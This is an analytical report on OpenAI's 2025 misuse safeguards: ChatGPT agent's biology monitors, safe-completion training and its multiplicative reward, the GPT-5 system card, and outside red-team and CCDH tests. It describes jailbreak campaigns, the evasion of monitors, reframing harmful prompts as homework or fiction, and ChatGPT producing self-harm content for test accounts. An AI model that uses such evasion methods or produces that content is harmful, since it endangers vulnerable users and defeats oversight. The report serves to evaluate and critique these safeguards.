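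Results can be quite different when novices have more time. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Participants with access to several companies' models, including o3, were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. Almost 90% of them reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work despite the models' safeguards. The study had only 57 participants and didn't test ChatGPT agent's two-tier monitor. Together with the trial by Hong and colleagues, it suggests that in mid-2025 models helped novices much more with computer-based problems than with laboratory work.

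### OpenAI's argument for release

OpenAI acknowledged that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after the release. It judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimized this risk, mainly because such a jailbreak would be hard to find, people looking for dangerous content might get banned, and OpenAI expected to discover and respond to public jailbreaks through the bounty and rapid remediation.

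The tests support the first reason to some extent. FAR.AI got through only some of the layers in 40 hours, and UK AISI needed increasingly sophisticated methods. But OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities as testers found them, and as AI Lab Watch points out, this leaves it unclear how hard it would be to find new ones. A more informative test would attack the final version and record how much effort the attacks took. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes something similar: a red team with at least the resources of a novice attacker tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes. The developer can then estimate how much the safeguards would slow down a real attacker, but OpenAI's card has no comparable figure.

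AI Lab Watch calls the assumption that users can't persistently jailbreak the system the shakiest part of OpenAI's case. It also doubts that bans will work, because people can use several accounts. OpenAI's threat model already lists both multiple accounts and the return of banned users. OpenAI did not publish a test of its countermeasures, although its framework suggests measuring how many accounts red-teamers can create without detection.

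OpenAI can quickly repair only the jailbreaks it knows about. People who want attention or a reward will reveal theirs, but someone planning an attack has good reason to keep theirs secret. OpenAI would then have to find the jailbreak in its own traffic, using monitors that the jailbreak has already evaded. OpenAI did fix one reported problem within one business day, after the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation showed that an attacker could take control of the computer that ChatGPT agent was using. But that attack combined a conventional security flaw with a hijacking of the agent, and the card doesn't give a typical repair time for the biology safeguards.

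The case for release therefore depends more on the monitors than on the model's training. If the trained refusals failed completely, the monitors would still block most dangerous answers, and the many blocks would expose the attacker to a ban. Without the monitors, the model would still handle most expert attacks safely, but about one in eight would succeed, and OpenAI would lose much of its ability to notice attacks, ban the users and find the jailbreaks it needed to fix. Training alone could not have supported the case for release, even though it had the better test scores. 12.1% of hard prompts got past it, compared with about 20% for the two-tier system, though the tests used different material.

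Outside reactions were mostly favorable. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, Teran praised the decision to act without proof of danger, the detailed system card and the use of outside testers. Teran compared the taxonomy to a traffic light, with red for weaponization, yellow for high-risk dual-use and green for general science. Teran emphasized detecting long patterns of misuse over blocking every dangerous question. The system card gives more weight to blocking. OpenAI first tries to prevent each dangerous answer, and uses enforcement against people who keep trying.

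AI Lab Watch was more reserved. It said OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time and moderately robust, about as good as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's and better than other companies'. A later post on the site, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, credits OpenAI with a reasonable plan centered on classifiers and decent evidence for it, but not with a full, valid safety case.

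The two assessments differ mainly in the standard they apply to OpenAI. Teran compared it with common practice among AI companies, few of which had published anything as detailed, while AI Lab Watch asked whether the evidence proved the conclusion. Teran also left open how well the system would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop an attacker, the points with the least published evidence.

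### Ordinary harmful tasks

OpenAI divided the work differently for less catastrophic misuse. ChatGPT agent can act on websites, so a user might ask it to find a stranger's private information or to gamble. The card's summary of safeguards against harmful tasks lists only safety training and "Watch mode", which pauses the agent in sensitive settings, such as an email account, if the user stops paying attention. Watch mode helps when the agent makes a mistake, but it does little against a user who wants the harm and keeps watching. OpenAI also blocks some websites and reviews accounts for abuse, but it describes no counterpart to the two-tier monitor for these tasks.

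The published scores therefore measure trained refusals. ChatGPT agent correctly refused 98.5% of the time in a test of privacy-invading tasks and 97% in a test of prohibited financial activities such as gambling. For high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, it refused 89% of the time, down from 98% for the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent. On a new set of difficult conversations modeled on real use, its answers complied with policy more often than o3's in every category, but its scores ranged from 0.989 for extremism to 0.803 for threatening harassment.

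The model broke the policy on threatening harassment in about 20% of these difficult conversations, a higher rate than with the expert biology prompts, and the card lists no second model to block those answers. The difference in safeguards makes sense because a threatening message or an improper bank transfer can do serious harm without endangering thousands of people. For these requests, OpenAI still relied mainly on the model's training.

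## August 2025: how safe-completion training works and what it changed

Three weeks after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it trained with a new method called safe-completion. This method trains the model based on the safety of its answer instead of the user's intent.

Yuan and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who described the method, begin with a flaw in o3: whether it answered or refused could depend on how a request was worded. They asked it twice for the same electrical specifications for setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. The first request read like an engineering problem, and o3 answered it in full and recommended components. The second began with "Tell me how to", and o3 refused in one sentence after reasoning that its policy prohibits instructions for using weapons.

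Either message could have come from someone preparing a fireworks display or someone building a bomb, and the information requested was equally dangerous in both. Refusal training had taught o3 to infer from the wording whether the user meant harm, so an attacker only had to word the request more innocently.

Refusal training also leaves policy writers with two bad options. They can have the model refuse all virology questions, which fails students and researchers, or let it answer and accept that it will sometimes give dangerous details.

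For the engineering version, GPT-5 instead declined to give the specifications, named the safety standards for professional displays and advised getting the manufacturer's data. It also offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier and a circuit template without numbers. The paper doesn't include GPT-5's answer to the second version, so the example can't show whether GPT-5 treats the two alike.

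### Three ways to respond

Safe-completion builds on deliberative alignment and keeps the fine-tuning stage almost the same. The main difference is the instruction that accompanies the policy when OpenAI generates the fine-tuning examples. The model now has three options rather than a choice between complying and refusing, shown here with invented questions about a dangerous bacterium.

| Response | When the model should use it | Example |
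|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The request is harmless | Which disease does it cause? |
| Safe-completion | The content is restricted but not completely prohibited | How do laboratories grow it? (general explanation only) |
| Refusal with redirection | The model can't safely fulfill any part of the request | How do I grow enough to infect people? |

In one of the paper's training examples, a user asks whether they can pay for gum and walk out of the store with earbuds in their bag. The model recognizes in its reasoning that this is a request for help with theft. It declines, warns about the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds. It also mentions "the obvious ethical issues", which comes close to the lecturing that models are supposed to avoid under the Model Spec.

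### From intent to "meaningful facilitation"

OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on illicit behavior, because the old one mostly described requests. The model had to refuse any prompt that asked for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or came too close to it. Yuan and colleagues consider this rule appropriate for GPT-4 in 2023 but too blunt for reasoning models, which can handle finer distinctions.

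Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it provides "meaningful facilitation", that is, if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. This depends on whether the answer gives step-by-step guidance, solves problems that arise, reveals sensitive data or supplies ideas. For example, if a user asks which strategies work best for car thieves, the model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods, but no details that a thief could act on.

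Intent still matters when the user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. This matches the Model Spec's rule against knowingly helping with a harmful plan. So OpenAI's description of the method as "output-centric" is accurate mainly for requests whose purpose is unclear.

The new standard isn't easy to apply, since how much an answer lowers a barrier depends on what the reader already knows and could find elsewhere. But that effect is probably easier to judge than a stranger's intentions, because the grader can examine the whole answer.

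### The reward

The biggest change is in reinforcement learning. Two reward models each score the final answer from 0 to 1. The safety score, s, is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline or minor violation.

The helpfulness score, h, can be high for either of two reasons. An answer is directly helpful if it does what the user asked. It is indirectly helpful if it serves the user's broader goals and well-being, for example by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting good alternatives. OpenAI then multiplies the two scores:

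r = h × s

Suppose a user asks how to grow the dangerous bacterium, and the reward models score four possible answers. The scores are invented. The last column shows the reward under a strict constraint, where any violation reduces it to zero.

| Answer | h | s | r = h × s | Reward under a strict constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full growth protocol | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
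| Safe overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overview with details that slightly violate the policy | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.665 | 0 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, the full protocol gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is. If OpenAI added them instead, the protocol would get 1.0, nearly as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. The bare refusal's actual reward is also much lower than the safe overview's, so the model learns to offer something useful within the policy.

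### Whether safety is a strict constraint

Yuan and colleagues write that the method maximizes helpfulness while "strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints". On OpenAI's website, they call the safety part of the reward a "safety constraint", but add that the penalty grows with the severity of the violation.

Because the penalty varies with severity, the model can gain by giving up some safety for enough extra helpfulness. In the example, the slightly violating answer receives a reward of 0.665 and the safe overview only 0.6, so training would push the model toward the violation. The reward rules out only answers with a safety score of zero.

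More generally, a violating answer beats a safe one when

safety score of the violating answer > helpfulness of the safe answer ÷ helpfulness of the violating answer.

In the example, the threshold is 0.6 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, and the violating answer's safety score of 0.7 exceeds it. If the only safe option were a bare refusal, the threshold would drop to about 0.11, and even a violating answer with a safety score of 0.2 would outscore the refusal. The incentive to break the policy is therefore strongest when the model can offer little help safely, which is likely with some of the most dangerous requests. OpenAI counteracts this by giving credit for indirect helpfulness. If a refusal with good alternatives scores 0.6 for helpfulness, the threshold returns to 0.63.

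How much this matters in practice depends on how OpenAI's safety model scores minor violations, which the company hasn't published. If the answer in the last row got 0.5 for safety instead of 0.7, its reward would be 0.475, which is lower than the overview's. Intermediate scores are meant only for borderline or low-severity violations, so the reward shouldn't encourage the model to give out a complete weapon recipe. The likely result is answers that go slightly past the limit. That may be tolerable if OpenAI has set the limit conservatively, as it says it does for biology.

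Scoring safety as pass or fail would not fully solve the problem, because reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward. If graders catch a certain kind of violation only 30% of the time, an answer with that violation and a helpfulness score of 0.95 still earns an average reward of 0.665.

Other researchers have tried different formulas. Yuan and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, an earlier method that treats safety as a constraint. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, uses a weighted sum in which the safety term "strictly dominates". If the safety weight is large enough, no amount of helpfulness can make up for an unsafe answer. When the researchers gave about equal weight to safety and to avoiding needless refusals, their model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests.

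*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models on a product of safety and helpfulness, much as OpenAI does. The gains often came from more helpfulness, while safety stayed about the same or fell slightly. For a language-teaching application, one training algorithm produced a safety score of 0.990 and a combined score of 3.650. Another scored 0.825 on safety but had a higher combined score, 3.884, because its answers were more helpful. These figures show that a product can rank a less safe result higher, but they don't predict GPT-5's behavior because OpenAI's reward models are different.

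A separate monitor is closer to a strict limit because it blocks any answer it classifies as prohibited, however helpful. It can still misclassify an answer or fail to check it.

### OpenAI's experiments

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first pair was a controlled comparison. They trained both models with a setup like o4-mini's, giving one refusal training and the other safe-completion training, and kept the architecture, the other training data and the amount of safety training the same. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. These are the models people used, but they also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so a difference in their results may have little to do with safe-completion training.

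The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. About 67% concerned illicit behavior, 14% hate, 10% sensitive information and 9% erotic content. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious, judged whether each answer violated the policy, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

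In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three types of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The dual-use gain appears in both comparisons, so the training method probably explains at least part of it. The 10-point gain on malicious prompts appears between o3 and GPT-5, but the controlled comparison shows no similar gain. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn safe-completion especially well, which could explain the difference. The many other changes between o3 and GPT-5 could also explain it.

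In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit behavior. The paper reports this in a footnote and says the additional failures are probably less severe. The result is unsurprising, because a model that tries to add something useful can misjudge how much to say, while a one-sentence refusal can't reveal anything dangerous. But illicit behavior is the largest category and includes weapons and cybercrime, so the result deserved more prominence.

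Helpfulness rose in both pairs, and by more than one point on malicious prompts in the controlled pair. Some of that increase follows from the rating scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, a refusal with safety education 2 and a refusal with useful alternatives 3. Safe-completion trains models to write the second and third kinds of refusal. These may be better for users, but the higher score doesn't mean the model met more of the original requests.

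### Severity and biology

The researchers also measured how dangerous the unsafe answers were. Another grader, which did not see OpenAI's policy, rated each answer negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. In both pairs, a smaller share of the safe-completion model's unsafe answers was rated moderate or high.

The biology evaluation used 620 prompts that could be dangerous to answer in full detail, along with some harmless ones that looked similar. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% were moderate or high in severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high).

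These percentages are shares of each model's unsafe answers. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so the number of moderately or highly harmful answers must have fallen by more than 65% (1 − 14.7/42.7). The percentages therefore didn't improve simply because the model gave many more mildly unsafe answers.

In the controlled pair, however, safe-completion training only matched refusal training on biological safety, though it raised helpfulness by about half a point. GPT-5's lower rate of unsafe biology answers may therefore come mostly from other improvements. The controlled result is still useful, because a student gets a better answer with no measured loss of safety. But it isn't a reason to rely less on monitors, since the new method didn't make unsafe biology answers rarer.

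Safe-completion may also make monitoring harder. A refusal is easy to recognize as harmless, but a partial answer about a pathogen contains real biology, and the monitor has to determine whether any of the details should have been withheld. The reward models also score one response at a time, so an attacker could collect many acceptable answers in separate conversations and combine them. Account review is more likely than the model to notice this.

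### Who graded the answers

Most of these results come from OpenAI's own models applying its rules. The safety grader uses the same kind of category policy that the reward model uses in training. A model can learn to satisfy such a grader without becoming equally safe by other standards. If the policy allows something dangerous, the grader will count it as safe. The intent classifier also tends to label some dual-use prompts malicious.

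To check the automated results, Yuan and colleagues had people compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behavior. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written which answer. They rated safety from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted 2 and 3 as safe.

| Human rating | Controlled, refusal | Controlled, safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
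|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Average safety, 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training produced a small but statistically significant gain in safety and a large gain in helpfulness. It also reduced the share of answers with the worst safety rating by 33% in that pair, and GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's. Reviewers who weighed safety and helpfulness together were much more likely to prefer the safe-completion models.

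The human ratings make it unlikely that the improvement is an artifact of OpenAI's graders. But reviewers rated about one in ten of GPT-5's answers unsafe or borderline unsafe. The reviewers were capable generalists rather than weapons experts, so they could easily have missed a technical detail that would help an attacker.

The results also provide little evidence about resistance to jailbreaks, because the prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use, where few people work hard to defeat the safeguards.

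### Outside research on partial answers

Later studies have examined whether a model can be both safe and useful when a request is ambiguous. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses 115 sets of prompts, each built around a task such as diagnosing a security weakness. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. The paper scores answers by multiplying safety by helpfulness, as OpenAI does, but grades safety as either 0 or 1.

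OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of the 20 models tested, but it was only 0.56, and the average across all the models was 0.42. A perfect score isn't realistic because a model can safely do little for a malicious request, but even on dual-use prompts GPT-5.4 reached only 0.63. GPT-5.4 also wrote the test prompts, which could have affected its result. The grader, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the models tested.

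Uppaal and colleagues found a high rate of unsafe content in general answers, which stayed on the risky topic but left out the procedure. Such answers can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that task were unsafe much less often.

This is a problem for OpenAI's definition of a safe-completion as "high-level, non-operational" guidance within the policy. GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question avoids the problem by offering a different task, the checklist for a supplier. Training might be safer if it rewarded offering a different task more than giving a general overview.

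Across the models, answers to planning tasks were the most consistently safe, and answers to requests for explanations or troubleshooting were much less so. Models evidently detect a request for step-by-step instructions more easily than a question whose answer happens to contain a dangerous fact. Answers to questions about hazardous substances had one of the lowest rates of consistent safety, even though they were often useful.

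Uppaal and colleagues think a model should help fully when the user's purpose is benign, give limited help when it is unclear, and refuse or redirect when it is malicious. This serves honest users better than giving everyone the same limited answer. But an attacker can also claim a benign purpose, as in the pyrotechnics request to o3. OpenAI's policy on high-risk biology avoids this problem by withholding detailed help whatever the stated purpose.

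*DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that interpret images, found even less partial help. GPT-5 models had the highest rate of safe completions, averaging only 7.9%. The smallest, GPT-5-Nano, reached 12.9% but was the least stable under slight changes to the inputs. Larger models were more stable but still mostly either complied or refused. Yuan and colleagues used text prompts, so their results may not apply to images.

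*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach than safe-completion. It keeps the model's existing boundary for refusals and adjusts the model's internal activity so that refusals include an explanation and constructive alternatives. This makes refusals more useful, as safe-completion does, without having the model answer part of a request it would otherwise decline.

Some outside evidence favors OpenAI. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to persuade users of clearly harmful ideas. GPT-5.1 tried in fewer than 10% of cases, continuing a decline among OpenAI's models, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused. The test doesn't isolate the effect of safe-completion training, but it gives no sign that OpenAI's models became more willing to do harm in general.

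### Self-harm and the comparison with GPT-4o

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, made the sharpest criticism of safe-completion. In October 2025, it published a comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o on 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them (53%) and GPT-4o to 52 (43%), as Landymore reported in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*. When asked for a fictional suicide note, GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 wrote one.

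According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), CCDH concluded that safe-completion prevents unsafe answers less effectively than the earlier refusal system. The totals are weak evidence for this because, if the answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from GPT-5 being about 3 points better to 22 points worse. Both models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt could be more precise.

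The two models also differ in much more than their safety training. OpenAI lists the fast model, gpt-5-main, as GPT-4o's successor, but gives developers direct access to the thinking model through the API. If CCDH tested the thinking model, it compared two different kinds of model. OpenAI's controlled pair better isolates the effect of safe-completion.

But the 9,000 prompts in OpenAI's main test had no self-harm category, so the results don't address CCDH's criticism. Judging an answer without considering the user's intent may work less well for self-harm than for crime. A broad overview of car theft gives a thief little help, but a general list of self-harm methods could endanger a reader in crisis even without instructions.

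The two organizations also define harm differently. CCDH counts an answer as harmful if it contains information that could enable self-harm, even alongside a warning. OpenAI's new policy on illicit behavior allows general information that doesn't meaningfully help with such behavior. In *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, Quinn relays CCDH's complaint that GPT-5's warnings were a "token gesture" because they often appeared right next to risky content.

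CCDH also found that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. Rewarding constructive alternatives could contribute to it, since many of them are offers to do something else. But the study can't separate this effect from other changes in GPT-5's style.

### OpenAI's reply and the safeguards around ChatGPT

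According to Landymore, OpenAI pointed to safeguards outside the model in its reply to CCDH. The company said CCDH had used the API rather than the ChatGPT interface, which has more guardrails. It also said the study did not reflect changes from early October, including parental controls and automatic routing of sensitive conversations to safer models.

Among other changes in October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 itself to recognize signs of distress more accurately. On difficult prompts about self-harm intent, its not_unsafe score rose from 0.874 for the August 15 version to 0.933 for the October 3 version, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. This cut the failure rate by almost half, from 12.6% to 6.7%. For nonviolent illicit requests, the score rose from 0.720 to 0.800. OpenAI warns that these error rates don't represent average use.

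OpenAI had a fair point that an API test doesn't measure the whole of ChatGPT. But in making this argument, OpenAI also conceded that the trained model is not enough protection by itself. In its reply, OpenAI did not say how many of the 63 harmful answers ChatGPT's other safeguards would have stopped.

An earlier test suggests they would have missed some. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes two conversations on September 16, 2025, through a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. The researchers sometimes added "This is for a presentation" to get past the model's reluctance. ChatGPT produced fictional suicide notes and plans for very low-calorie diets.

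In several answers, ChatGPT first promised to keep the content safe or educational and then gave material that CCDH considered harmful. Safe-completion could be expected to fail this way, with the model answering a version of the request that it treats as acceptable. The test can't show how often this happens because CCDH picked the 20 worst answers. The test also took place before the October changes.

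CCDH tested the ChatGPT interface again in late 2026, when parental controls were in place. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the test used four accounts for supposed 13-year-olds in the UK, Ireland, the US and Canada. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 41% of 120 initial prompts. The researchers then reworked the prompts that hadn't produced harmful answers, for example by presenting them as homework or fiction, and the total rose to 82%.

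The researchers had also linked each account to a parent's account. The Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent one, and the American and Canadian parents none. All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm, not eating disorders or drugs. Four accounts are too few to establish how often alerts fail, but the test shows that one of the safeguards OpenAI had cited in 2025 could miss whole subjects. The 41% can't be compared directly with the 53% from 2025 because CCDH used a different setup.

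Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, ran the same multi-step attacks on the API and app versions of several companies' products. The attacks covered six kinds of harm in a Canadian online safety bill and succeeded in 62% of attempts on ChatGPT's API and 38% on its app. Steel and colleagues can't tell whether the app's extra safeguards, the different models or both account for the gap, because the app mostly used a smaller model than the one tested through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one.

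Their results for other companies show that either kind of protection can work well against these attacks. Meta AI's app used a classifier to block harmful requests before the model could answer, and only 5% of attacks succeeded. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, which was tested through an API with few added safeguards, succeeded 2% of the time.

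## August 2025: how the GPT-5 system card divides the work

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, as a group of models. In ChatGPT, the fast gpt-5-main answers most questions and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking takes the harder ones. A router picks between them according to the type of conversation, its difficulty and what the user asks for. Smaller "mini" versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit.

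OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology, again without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It did so mainly to prepare for later updates that might be more capable. SecureBio tested versions of GPT-5 and o3 that did not refuse requests, and found GPT-5 about as capable as o3 in biology. The bigger change was that the safeguards now had to protect ChatGPT's main product and, for the first time with a High model, the API.

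### The layers and the models they cover

OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking and its mini version to refuse all requests for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use biology. OpenAI says safe-completion training made this behavior "further robust", but the evidence is thin because safe-completion training only matched refusal training on biological safety in OpenAI's own controlled comparison.

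For monitoring outside the model, OpenAI reused the topical classifier and the reasoning monitor from ChatGPT agent. Both run on all gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini traffic, and account review for biological threats covers the same two models. Because the monitors were the same, OpenAI reprinted the July accuracy results instead of repeating the tests. That is reasonable for the topical classifier, which only has to recognize biology, but less so for the reasoning monitor, which now has to judge partial answers more often. OpenAI also reused the one-hour novice quizzes from July, although the people who took them had used ChatGPT agent, not GPT-5.

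OpenAI doesn't list gpt-5-main or gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest version it offers developers, among the models that the biology monitors cover. Its later publications suggest that it left out gpt-5-main, the fast model, deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) treats "GPT-5.1" as High without separating the fast model from the reasoning one. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the first in the Instant series, the successors to gpt-5-main, to get the High rating and the safeguards it requires. The model that answered most ChatGPT questions therefore apparently lacked those safeguards for nine months.

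This left gpt-5-main with its training, OpenAI's general moderation in ChatGPT and the ordinary enforcement of OpenAI's usage policies. Its training was also weaker than gpt-5-thinking's. In tests with known jailbreaks, gpt-5-main scored 0.934 for not_unsafe on requests about nonviolent crime, while gpt-5-thinking scored 0.995, so gpt-5-main failed about 13 times as often (6.6% against 0.5%).

The arrangement is defensible if gpt-5-main knew too little biology to be dangerous, as a rating below High implies. The router may also have sent many difficult biology questions to gpt-5-thinking, where the monitors would check them. But OpenAI describes the router as a way to match questions with models, not as a safeguard.

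### What training achieved alone

OpenAI tested the trained models, with no monitor running, on the two sets of biology prompts it had used for ChatGPT agent. The scores are for the not_unsafe metric. ChatGPT agent's scores come from its own system card.

| Test prompts | o3 | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 0.829 | 0.879 | 0.921 | 0.936 |
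| Borderline and high-risk, resembling real traffic | 0.899 | 0.969 | 0.957 | 0.968 |

On both sets, gpt-5-thinking gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers as o3. It did better than ChatGPT agent, released three weeks earlier, on the red-teamers' prompts and slightly worse on the others. The mini version scored higher than the full model on both sets, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so the difference may be due to chance.

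OpenAI says the gap between these scores and 1.0 is the share of cases where the other safeguards "are needed and play an active role in creating safety". For the red-teamers' prompts, that share is 7.9%. Out of 1,000 such prompts, gpt-5-thinking would give an unsafe answer to 79, and the monitors would have to stop those answers.

The word "needed" is accurate, but the test doesn't support "play an active role", because it didn't run the monitors on the 79 answers. If the monitors caught roughly 80% of them, as ChatGPT agent's results suggest, about 15 would still reach the user. They could do better or worse on answers from a new model. OpenAI's explanation makes clear that it never expected training alone to be enough for the hardest prompts.

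### Attacks on the biology safeguards

Some of the red-team results come closer to testing the monitor on harmful answers the model had already produced. In one campaign, 19 testers with doctorates in biology spent a total of about 380 hours over ten days attacking gpt-5-thinking through the API. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Most contained some prohibited content, but OpenAI judged that only three included specific, actionable information of practical use in developing a biological weapon. It writes that the monitor would have blocked all three.

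A larger group attacked the model on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. They made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreaks, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI sorted the successes into six groups and reviewed ten examples from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. OpenAI says the other two were acceptable answers that its grading rubrics had misclassified as harmful.

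If OpenAI is right about those two, the monitor caught all 58 real jailbreaks. This is better evidence than the monitor's recall on hand-picked hard cases, because the model had failed to withhold these answers. But 58 is a small sample. A monitor that missed one jailbreak in 20 would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 58. The jailbreaks also came from only six kinds of attack, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

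Testers who tried to defeat both the monitor and the model got further. FAR.AI spent 80 hours testing the API, twice as long as it spent on ChatGPT agent. It found several partial vulnerabilities and a possible way around the whole monitoring system, but this made the answers much worse. It found no attack that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality output. OpenAI was fixing some of these weaknesses and planned to strengthen the system further after the release.

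The UK AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's refusals without making its answers less capable. The monitor flagged the content produced by all but one, which evaded every layer. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the system card on the day of the release. OpenAI again argues that an ordinary attacker, without the institute's special access, would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned.

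OpenAI wrote in September that it had improved its monitoring by testing it against a set of universal jailbreaks from the institute, and that it had trained its classifiers further in response to some of the institute's reports. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't report what the center found.

Human testers also tried to have harmful biological conversations with both gpt-5-thinking and o3, and judged gpt-5-thinking safer 60% of the time, with a 95% interval from 53% to 67%. In another campaign, testers tried to get as much weapons-related information as possible, as measured by ten rubrics. The two models' scores were similar, with o3 often revealing slightly more. These differences are smaller than the fixed prompts suggested, possibly because people who can try again find weaknesses in both models.

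### "Would have been blocked"

OpenAI's most favorable results are about jailbreaks the monitor would have blocked. To get these results, OpenAI has to check the monitor against conversations that have already happened, which differs in several ways from blocking a jailbreak in real use.

A real attacker can respond to the monitor by changing the wording, but the testers whose jailbreaks OpenAI reviewed afterward had no reason to disguise content they had already obtained. In real use, the monitor also has to receive the content and finish checking it before the user reads it.

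A check after the fact can also make the system look weaker than it is, because in real use the monitors might have stopped the conversation several messages earlier, before the model said anything useful. The system did block Gray Swan's testers during their conversations, once every four messages on average. This rate supports OpenAI's claim that persistent attackers leave a trail, but it doesn't show how often the monitors stopped the answers that mattered most.

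OpenAI writes that a prototype of the monitoring system was enabled in all of the biology campaigns, yet testers in the API campaign still obtained three useful answers. The prototype may have been weaker than the released monitor, or it may have recorded violations without blocking them. If it was weaker, the three answers are real failures of an earlier safeguard, and OpenAI's statement means that the newer version catches them.

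### Controls for API customers

OpenAI's API customers are developers, whose applications may have thousands of users that OpenAI can't identify. If a homework app sends a stream of dangerous biology questions, the attacker could be one student or the developer. Banning the developer would cut off everyone else who uses the app, but doing nothing would let the attacker continue.

OpenAI introduced safety identifiers, codes that let it trace abuse to a single user of an application. Suppose user 4,812 of a homework app keeps asking how to grow a dangerous bacterium. With the identifier, OpenAI can flag that user, hold back each answer until a monitor clears it, and reject all the user's future requests. In other cases, it may run the monitor while the model is writing and interrupt the answer if harmful details appear.

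OpenAI writes that it "may" withhold output from flagged users, which implies that unflagged users can sometimes see an answer before the check is complete. The model's training may therefore be the only layer certain to act in time on a user's first dangerous request. Interrupting the answer limits how much the user reads, but someone who needs a single temperature or concentration may already have it.

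The identifiers depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI recommends them to developers whose applications repeatedly send harmful biological requests, and may cut off those who refuse. OpenAI's current instructions still make the identifiers optional. They tell developers to keep blocked users from opening new accounts, because a new account could come with a new identifier. The identifiers don't carry over from one API to another unless the developer sends the same one to both. OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier, even if the block was a mistake.

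None of this helps if the developer is the attacker, because a developer can invent as many users as needed. OpenAI looks for signs that developers are trying to get around its safeguards and can delay their output or manually review or suspend their accounts. It may also require identity or payment information before a developer can use gpt-5-thinking.

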